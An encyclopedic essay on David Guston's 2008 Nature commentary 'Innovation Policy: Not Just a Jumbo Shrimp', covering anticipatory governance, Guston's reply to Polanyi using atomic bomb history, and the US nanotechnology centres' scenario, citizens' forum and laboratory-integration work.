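# David H. Guston's "Innovation Policy: Not Just a Jumbo Shrimp" (Nature, 2008)

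## What Guston argued in 2008 and how he came to it

Innovation policy is what governments do to promote or direct the making and spread of new technologies, from research grants and patents to tax credits. "Innovation Policy: Not Just a Jumbo Shrimp" is a commentary on innovation policy by the American political scientist David H. Guston, published in Nature in August 2008 (volume 454, pages 940–941). Guston's CV, hosted by Arizona State University, lists it among his invited or editorially reviewed pieces, separately from his peer-reviewed articles.

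With his title, Guston denied that "innovation policy" is a contradiction in terms like "jumbo shrimp", a stock English example because "jumbo" means huge and "shrimp" can also mean something tiny. The phrase can seem contradictory because a policy normally needs some idea of its aim, and innovations are things that nobody has made yet. According to a one-sentence summary in the India Environment Portal's catalogue, Guston (2008), in *Innovation policy*, accepted that policies to predict and direct innovative research might seem impossible in practice, but held that the social sciences point to a solution.

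His later papers indicate what the solution was, because he cites the commentary for it. Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger*, refers back to it for the practices of anticipating the outcomes of research, engaging the public while the research is going on, and integrating natural with social science. Put plainly, a society that cannot foresee where research will lead can still influence what the research does to people's lives, if it has built up the means to think ahead and adjust as it goes. (The account here relies on Guston's other writings and on works that cite the commentary, without recourse to its full text.)

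In June 2008, Nature started a monthly series of commentaries on innovation, as Reisner (2008) noted in *What Path Innovation*. In the same week as Guston's piece, the journal ran an editorial, *A case for nurture* (2008), which said that China, India and Brazil increasingly treated leadership in innovation as key to their competitiveness. The editors thought the link between innovation and economic strength was debatable, and said the reason to study innovation was its power to transform society.

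Guston had been involved with these questions for two decades. He graduated from Yale in 1987 with honours in technology and society, and spent that summer as an intern at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. He then earned a doctorate in political science at MIT and taught public policy at Rutgers for ten years. In January 2005 he moved to Arizona State University and its Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), which studies how to get more social benefit out of research. He became its co-director in July 2008, the month before the commentary came out.

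From October 2005 to September 2016 he also directed the university's Center for Nanotechnology in Society. Nanotechnology is the study and design of materials at roughly the scale of atoms and molecules. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, put about $13 million into the centre over its life, according to CSPO's *David Guston*, a biographical page. The centre's purpose was to study the social side of nanotechnology and help society make informed choices about it. When Guston argued in Nature that the social sciences had something to offer, he had been running a large trial of that idea for almost three years and had a stake in it.

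### Real-time technology assessment

Technology assessment tries to work out, preferably in advance, how a new technology will affect society. In the United States, the Office of Technology Assessment did this from 1974 until Congress abolished it in 1995. In *Real-time technology assessment* (2002), Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, then managing director of a science policy centre at Columbia University, argued that the office and others like it in Europe came to the problem too late. They called the old arrangement "science proposes, society disposes", meaning that researchers developed something and assessors then advised politicians on how to cope with it. Because the assessors worked for parliaments, they usually needed a political trigger before they could start, and they had little to do with laboratories.

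The alternative was to do the social research alongside the scientific research from the start. The two authors acknowledged that this idea was not new. They found it in a 1947 report to the US government by the economist John Steelman, who wanted social scientists to work with natural scientists on problems "so that many of them may not arise in the first instance." (Guston later traced the same sentence to 1945 congressional testimony by Detlev Bronk, a future president of the National Academy of Sciences.) They also borrowed from a Dutch approach, constructive technology assessment, which adds social considerations to the design criteria while engineers can still change the design.

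Real-time technology assessment has four components, which Guston and Sarewitz illustrated with nanotechnology. The first is case studies of past technologies that resemble the new one. For example, researchers hoped to use artificial cells to deliver drugs or clean up pollution. One could see these cells as the latest medical implants, after prosthetics and organ transplants, or as a further blurring of the natural and the artificial. In the second case, the nearest precedent is genetically modified organisms, and the public had responded differently to those in medicine and in farming. Guston and Sarewitz said that the case studies depend on picking the right precedent, but they gave no rule for picking it.

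They paired the history with research program mapping, their term for finding out who is working on what. The assessors search publications by computer, count them, interview researchers, and show the maps to those researchers for correction. A simple exercise of this kind in 1995 had already shown that nanotechnology drew in people from many fields who had little contact with each other.

The component they called communication and early warning tracks what the public hears and feels about a technology by analyzing media coverage, studying people's concerns and hopes, and repeating surveys. Their example was a kind of artificial crystal with tiny pores that could float in dirty air and trap pollutants. People want cleaner air but may not want to breathe in the crystals. It is better to learn this while the crystals are still a laboratory idea, and the authors blamed the dispute over genetically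 modified food on the lack of a satisfactory process for raising such worries in time.

Technology assessment and choice, the last component, brings scientists and lay people together, in roughly these steps:

1. The assessors visit laboratories and write a first scenario of where the work might lead, S.
2. Scientists and members of the public discuss it and produce altered versions, S′ and S″.
3. The scientists take these back to their colleagues, and perhaps change a research question or an intended application.
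4. Both groups record what they did and learned in interviews, surveys or diaries.
5. The assessors document whether S′ or S″ came about in place of S.

The idea behind this is that deliberation will lead researchers to choices that enhance the good effects of their work and reduce the bad ones. Guston and Sarewitz called this a testable hypothesis, but it is harder to test than they allowed. S is only the assessors' guess at where a laboratory was heading, and laboratories depart from such guesses for many reasons. Nobody can tell what the discussions changed without comparing the laboratory to a similar one that held none.

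They were more open about the practical obstacles. Nanotechnology was already too big and varied for any single assessment, so they proposed pilot projects. Public concern usually builds only after a product reaches the market, so ordinary people have the least reason to join a discussion early, when it would be most useful. They suggested choosing topics close to existing controversies and paying participants if necessary. For funding, they looked to the small share of research budgets that already went to studies of ethical, legal and social implications, as in the Human Genome Project. They knew of no US research programme with a built-in assessment of this kind, and they expected general acceptance to take decades, as it had for energy efficiency.

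### The Stanford licence and the 2006 essay

That proposal described a method but didn't explain why a university should adopt it when nobody requires it to and other work is better rewarded. Four years later, Guston took up this question in *Responsible Knowledge-Based Innovation*, a short reply to the sociologist Craig Calhoun and the journalist Jennifer Washburn, who had accused American universities of letting commerce corrupt them. Guston doubted that the charge would hold up, because elected governments had fully encouraged universities to go commercial. They had done so above all through the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let universities patent and license inventions made with federal money. He didn't expect that system to go away and wanted reformers to use it.

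His main example was the Cohen-Boyer patent on recombinant DNA, the basic technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health had written safety rules for this work, but they bound only researchers with federal funding, so private companies could ignore them. Stanford University, which managed the patent, sold licences at fairly low cost to anyone who wanted one and required licence holders to follow the federal rules. This extended the rules to companies that licensed the technique, without a new law.

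The University of Wisconsin's patent foundation went further than the government required in restricting the use of its stem cells. It forbade licensees to mix the cells with intact embryos, implant them in a uterus, or try to grow a whole embryo from them.

Guston took the two cases as proof that a university can attend to public and commercial values at the same time. He cautioned, though, that such conditions might work only for inventions as controversial as these. He also questioned why anyone should trust a university to know what the public good is, and imagined a religious university that patents a reproductive technology and restricts the licences on grounds of doctrine. One could add that the conditions end when the patent expires, and that Stanford's licence extended rules a public body had already written. The licence would have been much less useful for a technology that had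 no rules yet, as is usual for new technologies.

The essay's larger point was that a university's responsibility includes protecting the human subjects of research and getting inventions to market, but also wider duties to society. Universities already had institutional review boards for the first and technology transfer offices for the second. They had no office for the wider duties, so Guston proposed that they set up Centers for Responsible Innovation.

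These centres would give social scientists and humanities scholars a base on campus from which to study the university's own science and comment on it. Natural scientists would have a selfish reason to cooperate, because funding agencies had begun to ask for attention to social implications and a partner on campus would help with the application. Once there were enough centres, they could also lobby. Technology transfer officers had a national association that gave politicians figures on revenue and jobs, but nobody supplied anything comparable on what universities did for society outside the market. Guston conceded that figures on revenue and jobs would continue to persuade policymakers more readily than other kinds of analysis, but he wanted a rival interest group to lobby them too. He offered CSPO as preliminary proof that the idea could work.

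### Anticipating without predicting

Guston wanted all this to build a wider ability, which he called anticipatory governance. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defined it as a capacity, extended throughout society, to act on many kinds of input and manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". He had used nearly the same words in another 2008 text, quoted in *Responsible Innovation (RI) in the midst of an innovation crisis* (2020). The final clause of the definition matters most, because changing a technology gets expensive once firms have built factories and customers have formed habits around it.

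Guston used "governance" to mean more than government. He was interested in everything between going ahead with a new technology and banning it, the two choices that debates tend to offer. That included licences, liability rules, treaties, standards, codes of conduct, protest, and the decisions scientists make in the laboratory. Stanford's licence would be one example.

Anticipatory governance combines three activities. Foresight means working through several plausible futures to prepare for them, without predicting which will happen. Engagement is deliberation with the public about a technology still in development, and scientists and the public should each learn what the other values. Integration is joint work by social and natural scientists during the research, often in the laboratory. Guston insisted that the three belong together. Members of the public need scenarios to discuss, and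 social scientists in laboratories need to know what the public said.

They should also produce reflexivity, the habit of examining one's own assumptions, aims and role in shaping a technology. For example, a chemist becomes more reflexive when she asks for the first time who might breathe in the product.

In 2002, Guston and Sarewitz wrote that the development of technology is largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Guston nevertheless later made "anticipatory governance" the name of his own programme. He still did not think that technology was predictable, but he seems to have changed what he meant by "anticipate".

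In the later papers Guston derives "anticipate" from the Latin *ante*, beforehand, and *capere*, to take, and connects it with "capable" and "capacity". He uses it to mean getting ready, as an athlete trains before knowing how the match will go, rather than predicting or expecting. Nerlich (2014) supports the etymology, having found in the Oxford English Dictionary that one of the word's first meanings was taking possession of something beforehand, or spending money before one has it. But most people no longer use the word that way, and even sympathetic readers can miss Guston's meaning. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes anticipatory governance as preparedness "based on knowledge of what may come in the future", whereas Guston wants preparedness because he thinks that knowledge is not available.

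The case for separating the two goes back to 2002, when the US government was promising sweeping benefits from nanotechnology and the software entrepreneur Bill Joy was warning of machines that copy themselves out of control. Guston and Sarewitz argued that society didn't have to find out in advance which of them was right. Nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far ahead, yet building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, moves interest rates a little, watches what happens, and moves them again. Good decisions about complicated systems require close monitoring and a readiness to correct course, but not accurate foreknowledge.

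This is a sound answer to anyone who thinks planning is pointless without prediction, as the chemist Michael Polanyi came close to arguing in the 1960s. But the examples make the case look somewhat stronger than it is. Hurricanes come back every year, so planners know a good deal about their effects, and as the authors observed, Americans more or less agree they are bad. A central bank can reverse a rate cut a month later. A really new technology has no such record, people disagree about whether they want it, and some of its effects can't be reversed.

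Foresight also needs a way to decide which futures deserve attention, since nobody can prepare for all of them. Guston selects them by plausibility rather than probability. By 2010 he admitted that the concept was underdeveloped, and his centre had held an international workshop on it in November 2009. His conference slides for Guston (2011), in *Anticipatory Governance*, include "Plausible to whom?" in a map of remaining questions. Leaving the judgment to experts would bring back something close to a forecast, because they will tend to call plausible whatever they think fairly likely, but accepting any future that anyone finds plausible would make the list endless.

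## Can research be steered if it cannot be predicted? The atomic bomb

A critic could accept Guston's distinction between preparing and predicting and still argue that any attempt to direct research does harm. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher of science, made the classic case for this view in 1962. Guston answered him fifty years later in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger*, published in *Minerva*, whose first issue had carried Polanyi's essay. The article makes a fuller argument than the two-page Nature commentary, and that argument can't be assumed to be part of the 2008 piece.

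### Polanyi's case for leaving science alone

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) argued against a movement he had watched grow in Britain. In January 1943, a meeting of the Association of Scientific Workers filled a large London hall and resolved that research should no longer be an end in itself. Reports that Soviet scientists were successfully following the state's five-year plans had encouraged the resolution. Polanyi respected the motives but thought the aim "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

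His argument starts from how scientists cooperate. Suppose a group has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Giving each helper a separate share of the pieces won't work, because few pieces in any one share will fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of each other, so that whenever one places a piece, the others look for the next move it makes possible. Nobody plans the result, because nobody knows the picture. If a manager gave all the orders, the group could make only the moves that one person thought of.

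Polanyi compared this to a market. Scientists adjust to each other through published results, as buyers and sellers do through prices. Each scientist picks a problem that is neither too easy nor too hard for him, and judges its worth by standards the profession shares. Adam Smith's "invisible hand" turns these separate choices into the fastest progress available.

Polanyi added that the steps of that progress are unpredictable, and that its practical benefits are "doubly unpredictable" because they are by-products of those steps. He concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In his view, anyone who steers research towards a useful goal is aiming at a result he can't predict, and takes scientists away from the problems they are best placed to solve.

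His example was a January 1945 broadcast of the BBC radio programme the Brains Trust, on which he appeared with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. By his account, someone asked them about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing its energy according to Einstein's equation E = mc². If he and Russell could not foresee this months beforehand, Einstein could hardly have taken it into account at the turn of the century, when a dozen or more major discoveries were still needed to get from relativity to the bomb.

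Polanyi also reported a case of failed planning. In the summer of 1945, the committee that advised on university funding asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects for universities to develop. Polanyi helped draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. It called for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody ever mentioned this to him at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. He thought the episode proved that a central authority can't improve on what scientists do by themselves. One half-hearted exercise is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and this one dealt with the balance between subjects, not the effects of research on society.

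Polanyi had better grounds for his distrust in what governments had done to science in his lifetime. As Guston recounts, he had seen politics destroy the scientific community in Hungary and then in Germany, and had examined Soviet science firsthand. In 1940 he founded the Society for Freedom in Science. He had also once trusted a government too much. His friend, the physicist Leo Szilard (1968), recalled in *Reminiscences* that in early 1933 Polanyi was one of many in Berlin who thought civilized Germans would not stand for anything really rough. Polanyi turned down a chair at Manchester, but by the middle of the year he wanted it. Guston puts his flight after the Nuremberg race laws, but those came only in 1935. When Polanyi wrote that a state can kill a science, he could point to the Soviet Union, which had stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years.

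### Two men who thought of the bomb early

Guston contrasted Polanyi with two other scientists. The English chemist Frederick Soddy worked with Ernest Rutherford at the start of the twentieth century and helped show that radioactive elements turn into other elements. He and Rutherford understood that this process gives off millions of times more energy than any chemical reaction. Soddy was writing about "atomic energy" by 1903 and may have been the first to use the term.

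In *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, Soddy (1912) saw early that the energy from transmuting elements would matter more than the materials. He reasoned that turning silver into gold would probably be ruinous, because heavier elements seem to hold more energy and someone would have to supply the difference. If transmutation ever became practical, its material products would matter little more than those of burning fuel. He did not know how anyone would start or control the process, but he expected it to transform the world for the better.

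The First World War changed Soddy's mind. Chemists took a process for making fertilizer and used it to make explosives, and Soddy concluded that governments would use any technical resource for military purposes. H. G. Wells had made the same point in *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Wells dedicated the novel to Soddy's popular book on radium, and Soddy recommended it to his students that October. By 1915 Soddy feared atomic war. He won the 1921 Nobel Prize in chemistry, but he spent more and more of his time on economic and political theories that few people accepted, and his scientific reputation declined.

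Szilard read Wells's novel in Berlin in 1932 and took it for fiction. In September 1933, by then a refugee in London, he read in a newspaper that Rutherford had dismissed talk of industrial atomic energy as moonshine. Thinking about this as he crossed a street, he saw how it might be done. If the atoms of some element each gave off two neutrons after absorbing one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction, with every split atom setting off more.

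Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and then assigned it to the British Admiralty, because under British law only a government-owned patent could stay secret. He said he wanted secrecy because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean. He also looked for £2,000 to have all ninety-two elements tested. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann consulted Polanyi, who thought the experiment should be done, and tried to raise the money but failed.

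Szilard's own guesses, beryllium and then indium, were wrong. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn in Berlin had split the uranium atom, and he asked for the patent back.

### The inference Guston rejects

Guston rejects the assumption that society has to predict the results of research before it can steer research towards good ends. He also objects to the radio story's reasoning that because two clever men failed to think of the bomb, nobody could have. But he doesn't claim that Soddy's success makes prediction possible. Einstein's equation did not lead directly to the bomb, and the American scientists could have made the same poor choices as the Germans.

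To explain the alternative, Guston borrows Polanyi's jigsaw and adds a rule that whatever the finished puzzle shows becomes real. The pieces so far are orange and black, so they could belong to a pumpkin or a tiger. Polanyi would have the players carry on until the picture is complete, but Guston thinks they should ask now what happens if it is a tiger. Although they don't yet know which it is, they can think about what they would need in each case, and they should do this for the tiger before the last piece is in place.

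A conversation Szilard recorded from early 1939 illustrates the point better than anything in Soddy's life. Szilard wanted American physicists to keep quiet about the chance of a chain reaction in uranium, and sent word of this to Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter in the field. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and their colleague Isidor Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said the possibility was remote, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

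None of the three had to know whether the chain reaction would work. A modest chance of something terrible was enough to justify precautions, provided their burden was small by comparison. This seems the best reason for preparing without predicting, but it depends on a rough probability, whereas Guston prefers to ask whether a future is plausible.

Guston takes that idea from Polanyi too. In a 1967 essay, also in *Minerva*, Polanyi observed that scientists take up only ideas they find plausible, which they judge by a trained intuition they can't fully put into words. They had ignored Immanuel Velikovsky, who held that Venus began as a comet from Jupiter, even after a spacecraft confirmed his prediction that the planet is very hot. So a correct prediction may be implausible. Guston adds that an idea can be plausible without being a firm prediction, as long as people know enough to start imagining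 the whole.

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" shows the risk of letting experts decide which futures are worth preparing for. His advice would have ruled out atomic power on the very day Szilard needed it to be considered. But a standard loose enough to include Soddy's ideas in 1903 would also have included a lot of nonsense.

### How well the reply stands up

Guston calls the contrast between Soddy and Polanyi "almost a natural experiment", but it isn't one, because he chose Soddy knowing how Soddy's forecast had turned out. The historian Spencer Weart has traced how fantasies of destroyed planets, transforming rays and shining future cities took hold long before anyone discovered fission, and how people projected their hopes and fears onto the few facts then available about radioactivity. Soddy's bomb was one of many such visions, and his earlier forecast of an atomic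 utopia has not come true. To find out whether scientists can anticipate the uses of their work, one would have to collect the forecasts of a whole period, including the forgotten ones, and count how many were useful.

Polanyi's example is no better. Guston looked up the BBC transcript and found that the question was whether it made "any practical difference" if relativity was true. Polanyi answered philosophically, saying that the theory brings us closer to a medieval picture of the world. Guston thinks Polanyi must have known about the link to the bomb, because he had read Wells, knew Soddy and had heard about the chain reaction from Szilard. Guston accuses him of changing the story to protect the autonomy of science.

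The transcript shows that Polanyi's account was wrong, but he was describing a live broadcast seventeen years later and may simply have misremembered it. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, points out that relativity has little to do with making a bomb. E = mc² helps to explain where the energy comes from but not how to release it, and physicists can work out the energy of fission without it. So Polanyi could have known all about chain reactions and still not thought of them as a use of relativity. Those who foresaw the bomb started from radioactivity, so his failure to name a use for relativity shows very little about whether people could have seen the bomb coming.

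The history of the atomic bomb supports Polanyi's narrower claim that discoveries are unpredictable. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi's team caused fission in 1934 without recognizing it, and that the world's physicists and chemists missed it for four more years. But once scientists had recognized fission, governments steered the work very effectively. The United States spent $1.83 billion and at the peak employed about 125,000 people to turn the discovery into a weapon. Polanyi allowed for such emergencies and said he was setting aside research in government and industrial laboratories, but these exceptions include much of the research whose effects people worry about.

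Guston concedes that Soddy failed to convince either the public or scientists like Polanyi that atomic weapons were a foreseeable danger. He also thinks Soddy gave up too much to be a model for anyone else, and prefers the younger Soddy, who talked to the public about his research while he was still doing it. Guston may underrate Soddy, who did reach one important reader, Szilard, through Wells's novel. Weart describes Szilard as uniquely qualified to face the questions of nuclear energy and secrecy in 1939 because he alone had concentrated on them for over five years.

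Szilard was ready, but almost nobody else was. According to Ord, three other physicists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish on it, but he published anyway. By the end of April 1939 Germany had a secret nuclear project. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's historical study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credits Szilard with getting many other sensitive results withheld. Grace concluded that this probably slowed the Germans somewhat but may not have mattered much, because they fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

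Szilard's other famous step was the letter he and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt about the bomb in August 1939. It led to a committee that, according to Ord, was badly run and short of money, and the American effort accelerated only after British scientists pressed their findings on Washington. In 1945 Szilard wrote a petition that, according to the Nuclear Museum, argued against atomic attacks on Japan at least until the country had seen the terms of peace and had a chance to surrender. The United States dropped the bombs that August.

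Foresight can even make things worse. Szilard could have begun his search in Britain if Weizmann had found the £2,000. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he hadn't begun it there, because the work might have given Germany the bomb first.

Szilard is also a poor precedent for anticipatory governance, which depends on open discussion with the public, because he wanted the public to know nothing. He had good reason with Hitler in power, but we can't learn much from the bomb about whether public discussion works. Guston proposes having social scientists work alongside natural scientists to remedy the isolation of scientists like Soddy and Szilard, but nobody tried that in 1939.

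Polanyi's worry about freedom deserves a more direct answer than Guston gives it. Polanyi's argument is strongest against a central authority that tells scientists what to study. It is much weaker against asking them to discuss where their work might lead, since they would still choose their own problems and would know more when they chose. Polanyi might have replied that such requests tend to become conditions when they come from whoever funds the laboratory. That is a fair warning about how to make the requests, but a condition on a grant is far less severe than the Soviet Union's suppression of genetics.

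## Anticipation in practice: the US nanotechnology programme

Congress attached mild conditions of this kind to nanotechnology research in 2003. President Clinton had launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal research on matter roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size and to promote American competitiveness, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009).

The U.S. Congress gave the initiative a legal basis in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Public Law 108-153). The Act requires interdisciplinary nanotechnology centres to include activities on societal, ethical and environmental concerns. It also calls for combining research on those concerns with technical research "insofar as possible", and for public input through "regular and ongoing public discussions" such as citizens' panels. These provisions come close to what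 Guston calls integration and engagement, and they were still in the Act as amended to December 2022. But the clause on public input doesn't oblige anyone to act on what the public says.

The initiative called its goal in this area "responsible development". To support it, the National Science Foundation funded Guston's centre in Arizona and another at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, the Arizona centre began with a five-year award of $6.2 million. Guston put the total for both centres at roughly $25 million over ten years, while the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024) puts it at over $23 million. Guston estimated that social science and ethics received less than one percent of the government's nanotechnology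 spending.

### Scenes from possible futures

For its foresight work, the Arizona centre wrote short fictional scenes, some in the style of advertisements from the future. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reprints some that the centre gave to members of the public. One describes a brain chip that streams information into its owner's head overnight, so that the owner wakes up knowing it. Owners first have to take nine months of classes to learn to think with the chip, and they can't sleep without a magnetic cage locked to the head and neck. In another, a company sells a system that reads the DNA in a city's sewage and matches it to a national registry in less than a second. Each scene begins with a question, such as what the reader thinks of tracking people by their genetic material.

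The centre's practical but partial answer to Guston's question "Plausible to whom?" was to have scientists who worked at the nanoscale check the scenes for technical plausibility. A nanoscientist can judge whether a machine might read DNA that quickly. But the sewage scene also depends on a government keeping almost everyone's DNA on file and letting the police search it, and nanoscientists know no more than anyone else about whether that will happen.

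The initiative's 2007 strategic plan endorsed scenarios of this sort. Guston says they were meant to provoke scientists, teach students and give the public something concrete to talk about. The Arizona centre (CNS-ASU) listed its scenario methods among the major achievements of its third year. A better test of these methods is whether people can use the scenarios, and the centre tried this in its largest public engagement exercise.

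### The citizens' forum

The first National Citizens' Technology Forum took place in March 2008, five months before Guston's commentary appeared in Nature. Its topic was the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. The organizers adapted the Danish consensus conference, in which ordinary citizens study a technology, question experts and agree on recommendations.

More than 350 people applied, and the organizers picked 89 for six sites from New Hampshire to California. Everyone received a background paper of about sixty pages, which included the scenes. The groups met locally for a weekend, joined the other sites and several experts in nine two-hour online sessions, and met for a second weekend to write their reports. Those who finished got $500. Hamlett and his co-authors count 74 participants. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, could compare answers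 from before and after the forum for at most 73 people.

All six groups worried about whether regulation would work and wanted the public to have more information. Five asked for fair access to enhancements and wanted research money to go to treating disease first.

The participants also became better informed. On average they answered four of six factual questions correctly beforehand and 5.3 afterwards. The share with no opinion on whether the risks of using nanotechnology for enhancement exceeded the benefits fell from 55% to 3%. The share who saw more risk than benefit rose from 6% to 28%, and the share who saw more benefit than risk rose from 23% to 46%. So the discussion didn't simply frighten people, as promoters of new technologies often fear it will.

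People also learned to distinguish between uses of the technology. Support for sending information to the brain during sleep, as in the brain chip scene, fell from 37% to 26%, but support for implants that catch diseases early stayed at 89%. These results could be more useful to an official deciding what to fund than a poll on whether Americans like nanotechnology.

A common objection to such panels is that members drift towards the view most of the group already holds. Cobb tested for this and found little sign of it. On risks and benefits, only one of the six groups moved further in its initial direction, and that shift was not statistically significant.

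There are better reasons for caution. Cobb calls the design quasi-experimental because the organizers did not choose participants at random or assign anyone to a comparison group. People might have learned nearly as much, at far less cost, by only reading the background paper, and Cobb doubts that such conferences are clearly better than cheaper methods. Gains in knowledge did not explain who changed their minds. The panels also underrepresented Republicans, who made up 9% of participants but 27% of the country.

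Some of the published figures also need to be read with care. Hamlett and colleagues report that the share who thought insurers should pay for most enhancements fell from 74% to 55%, while Cobb's article reports a fall from 40% to 38%. Hamlett's figures seem to leave out everyone who was undecided. The main change was that the share who thought individuals should pay for themselves rose from 14% to 32%.

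The forum's biggest weakness was that nobody in government had agreed to listen. In Denmark, the Board of Technology takes the citizens' recommendations to parliament. The American organizers told recruits that they would be advising policymakers, but according to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter on the exercise, the forum had no formal or direct link to any policymaker's decision. By the end of the month, the participants felt more competent to discuss such issues but less confident that their views could affect politics, and that doubt was probably justified.

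### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, a colleague of Guston's at Arizona State, led the work on integration. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011), an annual report on the project to the National Science Foundation, describes how ten doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities each joined two similar laboratories, which were in different countries in all but one case. With the help of associated researchers, the project involved over twenty laboratories in a dozen countries.

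The student watched the work and regularly asked the scientists to talk through a decision they were making, including which considerations mattered to them and what else they could do. The student then reported observations back to the group. After several weeks the scientists usually gave longer answers. A scientist might begin to mention environmental or ethical concerns, or notice an option that had not seemed open before. Fisher calls a resulting change "midstream modulation" because it happens after funders have chosen the research topic but before there is a product.

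The most common result was a change in how scientists talked. One laboratory director told a student named Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, one participant exclaimed while talking with her, "I guess this really is a decision!" Another scientist denied that his laboratory had any politics, then looked at his own diagram of the project and pointed to places where he saw some.

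Sometimes the scientists also did something different:

- After a student's talk on ethics and safety set off an argument, several people in one laboratory went back to wearing lab coats.
- A researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He had found none after the wet cycle, so he switched to the dry cycle, an idea that had come up in an earlier session with the student, and the results were much more revealing.
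- A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.
- One researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials in the ordinary rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste. The group couldn't decide. He complained that the whole discussion might have been a "waste of time", although he later began writing an opinion piece with the student about why such discussions are worth having.

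These cases show that a visiting social scientist can influence laboratory research, but not how often this happens. Fisher and Guston chose the examples, and both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so there was no laboratory without one for comparison. The detergent researcher might eventually have turned to the dry cycle without a visitor.

A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that some of the changes had lasted and others hadn't, and suggested that they lasted only where they related to a student's own research motivations. If this is typical, it is a serious limitation, because the social concerns that most need outside support are the ones that get in the way of research.

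The laboratories in the project had also agreed to take part, but some others were less willing. The National Science Foundation encouraged all its nanoscale research centres to support work on nanotechnology's social aspects, but *The larger world of nano*, in Physics Today, reported that some centres had not engaged constructively with social scientists.

### Did any of it reach society?

Guston's proposal is about societal outcomes, meaning how research affects people's lives, including who gains and who loses. Changes in a laboratory are at least one step away from those outcomes. A lab coat protects the person wearing it. The detergent study could help keep particles off many dinner plates, but only if a manufacturer changes the product or a regulator requires it. The question about waste needed a rule that the laboratory had no power to make. Fisher and Guston rightly point out that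 such discussions can reveal gaps in policy, but somebody then has to take the problem to policymakers.

Researchers at the Santa Barbara centre took a more conventional route and testified to Congress and to federal and state agencies, according to UC Santa Barbara's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment*. Testimony often changes nothing, but it put their findings in front of people who write rules, which the citizens' forum never did.

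In *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering*, Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues (2019) reviewed the Arizona centre's record three years after it closed. They use "engaged" to describe social science that tries both to produce knowledge and to make scientists more reflexive and responsive to society. They judge the centre by what it contributed to those two capacities, because they reason that these will ultimately make research systems serve society better.

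That last step most needs evidence, and a review of a single centre can't easily supply it. Scientists' attitudes may have changed over those ten years for other reasons, including the funding agencies' growing interest in social implications. Guston and Fisher are also among the review's five authors. They knew the work better than anyone, but only an outsider could judge convincingly whether the centre was worth the money.

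Later events suggest that the centres' methods did not become routine. In July 2024 the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, which supports the initiative, brought ten social scientists together with federal nanotechnology officials. Jason Delborne, who had helped run the Wisconsin panel in 2008, helped open the meeting. Participants suggested that funding calls require or reward including social scientists, and that communities have a say earlier in a technology's development. They also noted that agencies typically measure research by patents, publications and market success, and proposed also measuring how fairly risks and benefits are distributed.

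Congress had called for public discussion and integrated research more than twenty years earlier. They had to be suggested again, which suggests they had not become normal practice. But a federal office was still interested in the ideas nearly a decade after the centres' funding ended, and one of the forum's organizers was there to argue for them.

### Objections to anticipation

Nordmann's more basic complaint is that scenes of the future are the wrong tool. He accepts that people should prepare for the unexpected. Firefighters can train for an airliner crashing into a nuclear power plant because airliners and power plants belong to the world they already know. But a society with machines that read minds depends on breakthroughs that may never come, and its members would be used to the machines and might think about privacy quite differently.

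Nordmann argues that judging such people's technology by our own values is paternalistic. He also thinks the idea that anyone can steer history towards or away from their world is an illusion, and possibly a dangerous one. People who focus too much on imagined futures can miss what is happening now. His example is fracking, which he says assessors were slow to notice because they were preoccupied with the latest scientific advances.

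He would keep the scenes but stop treating them as possible futures. He suggests we read them as we would a description of a utopia, asking whether we would want to live there rather than whether it is coming. Once we think of a future as already partly formed, all we can do is prepare for it or adjust it a little.

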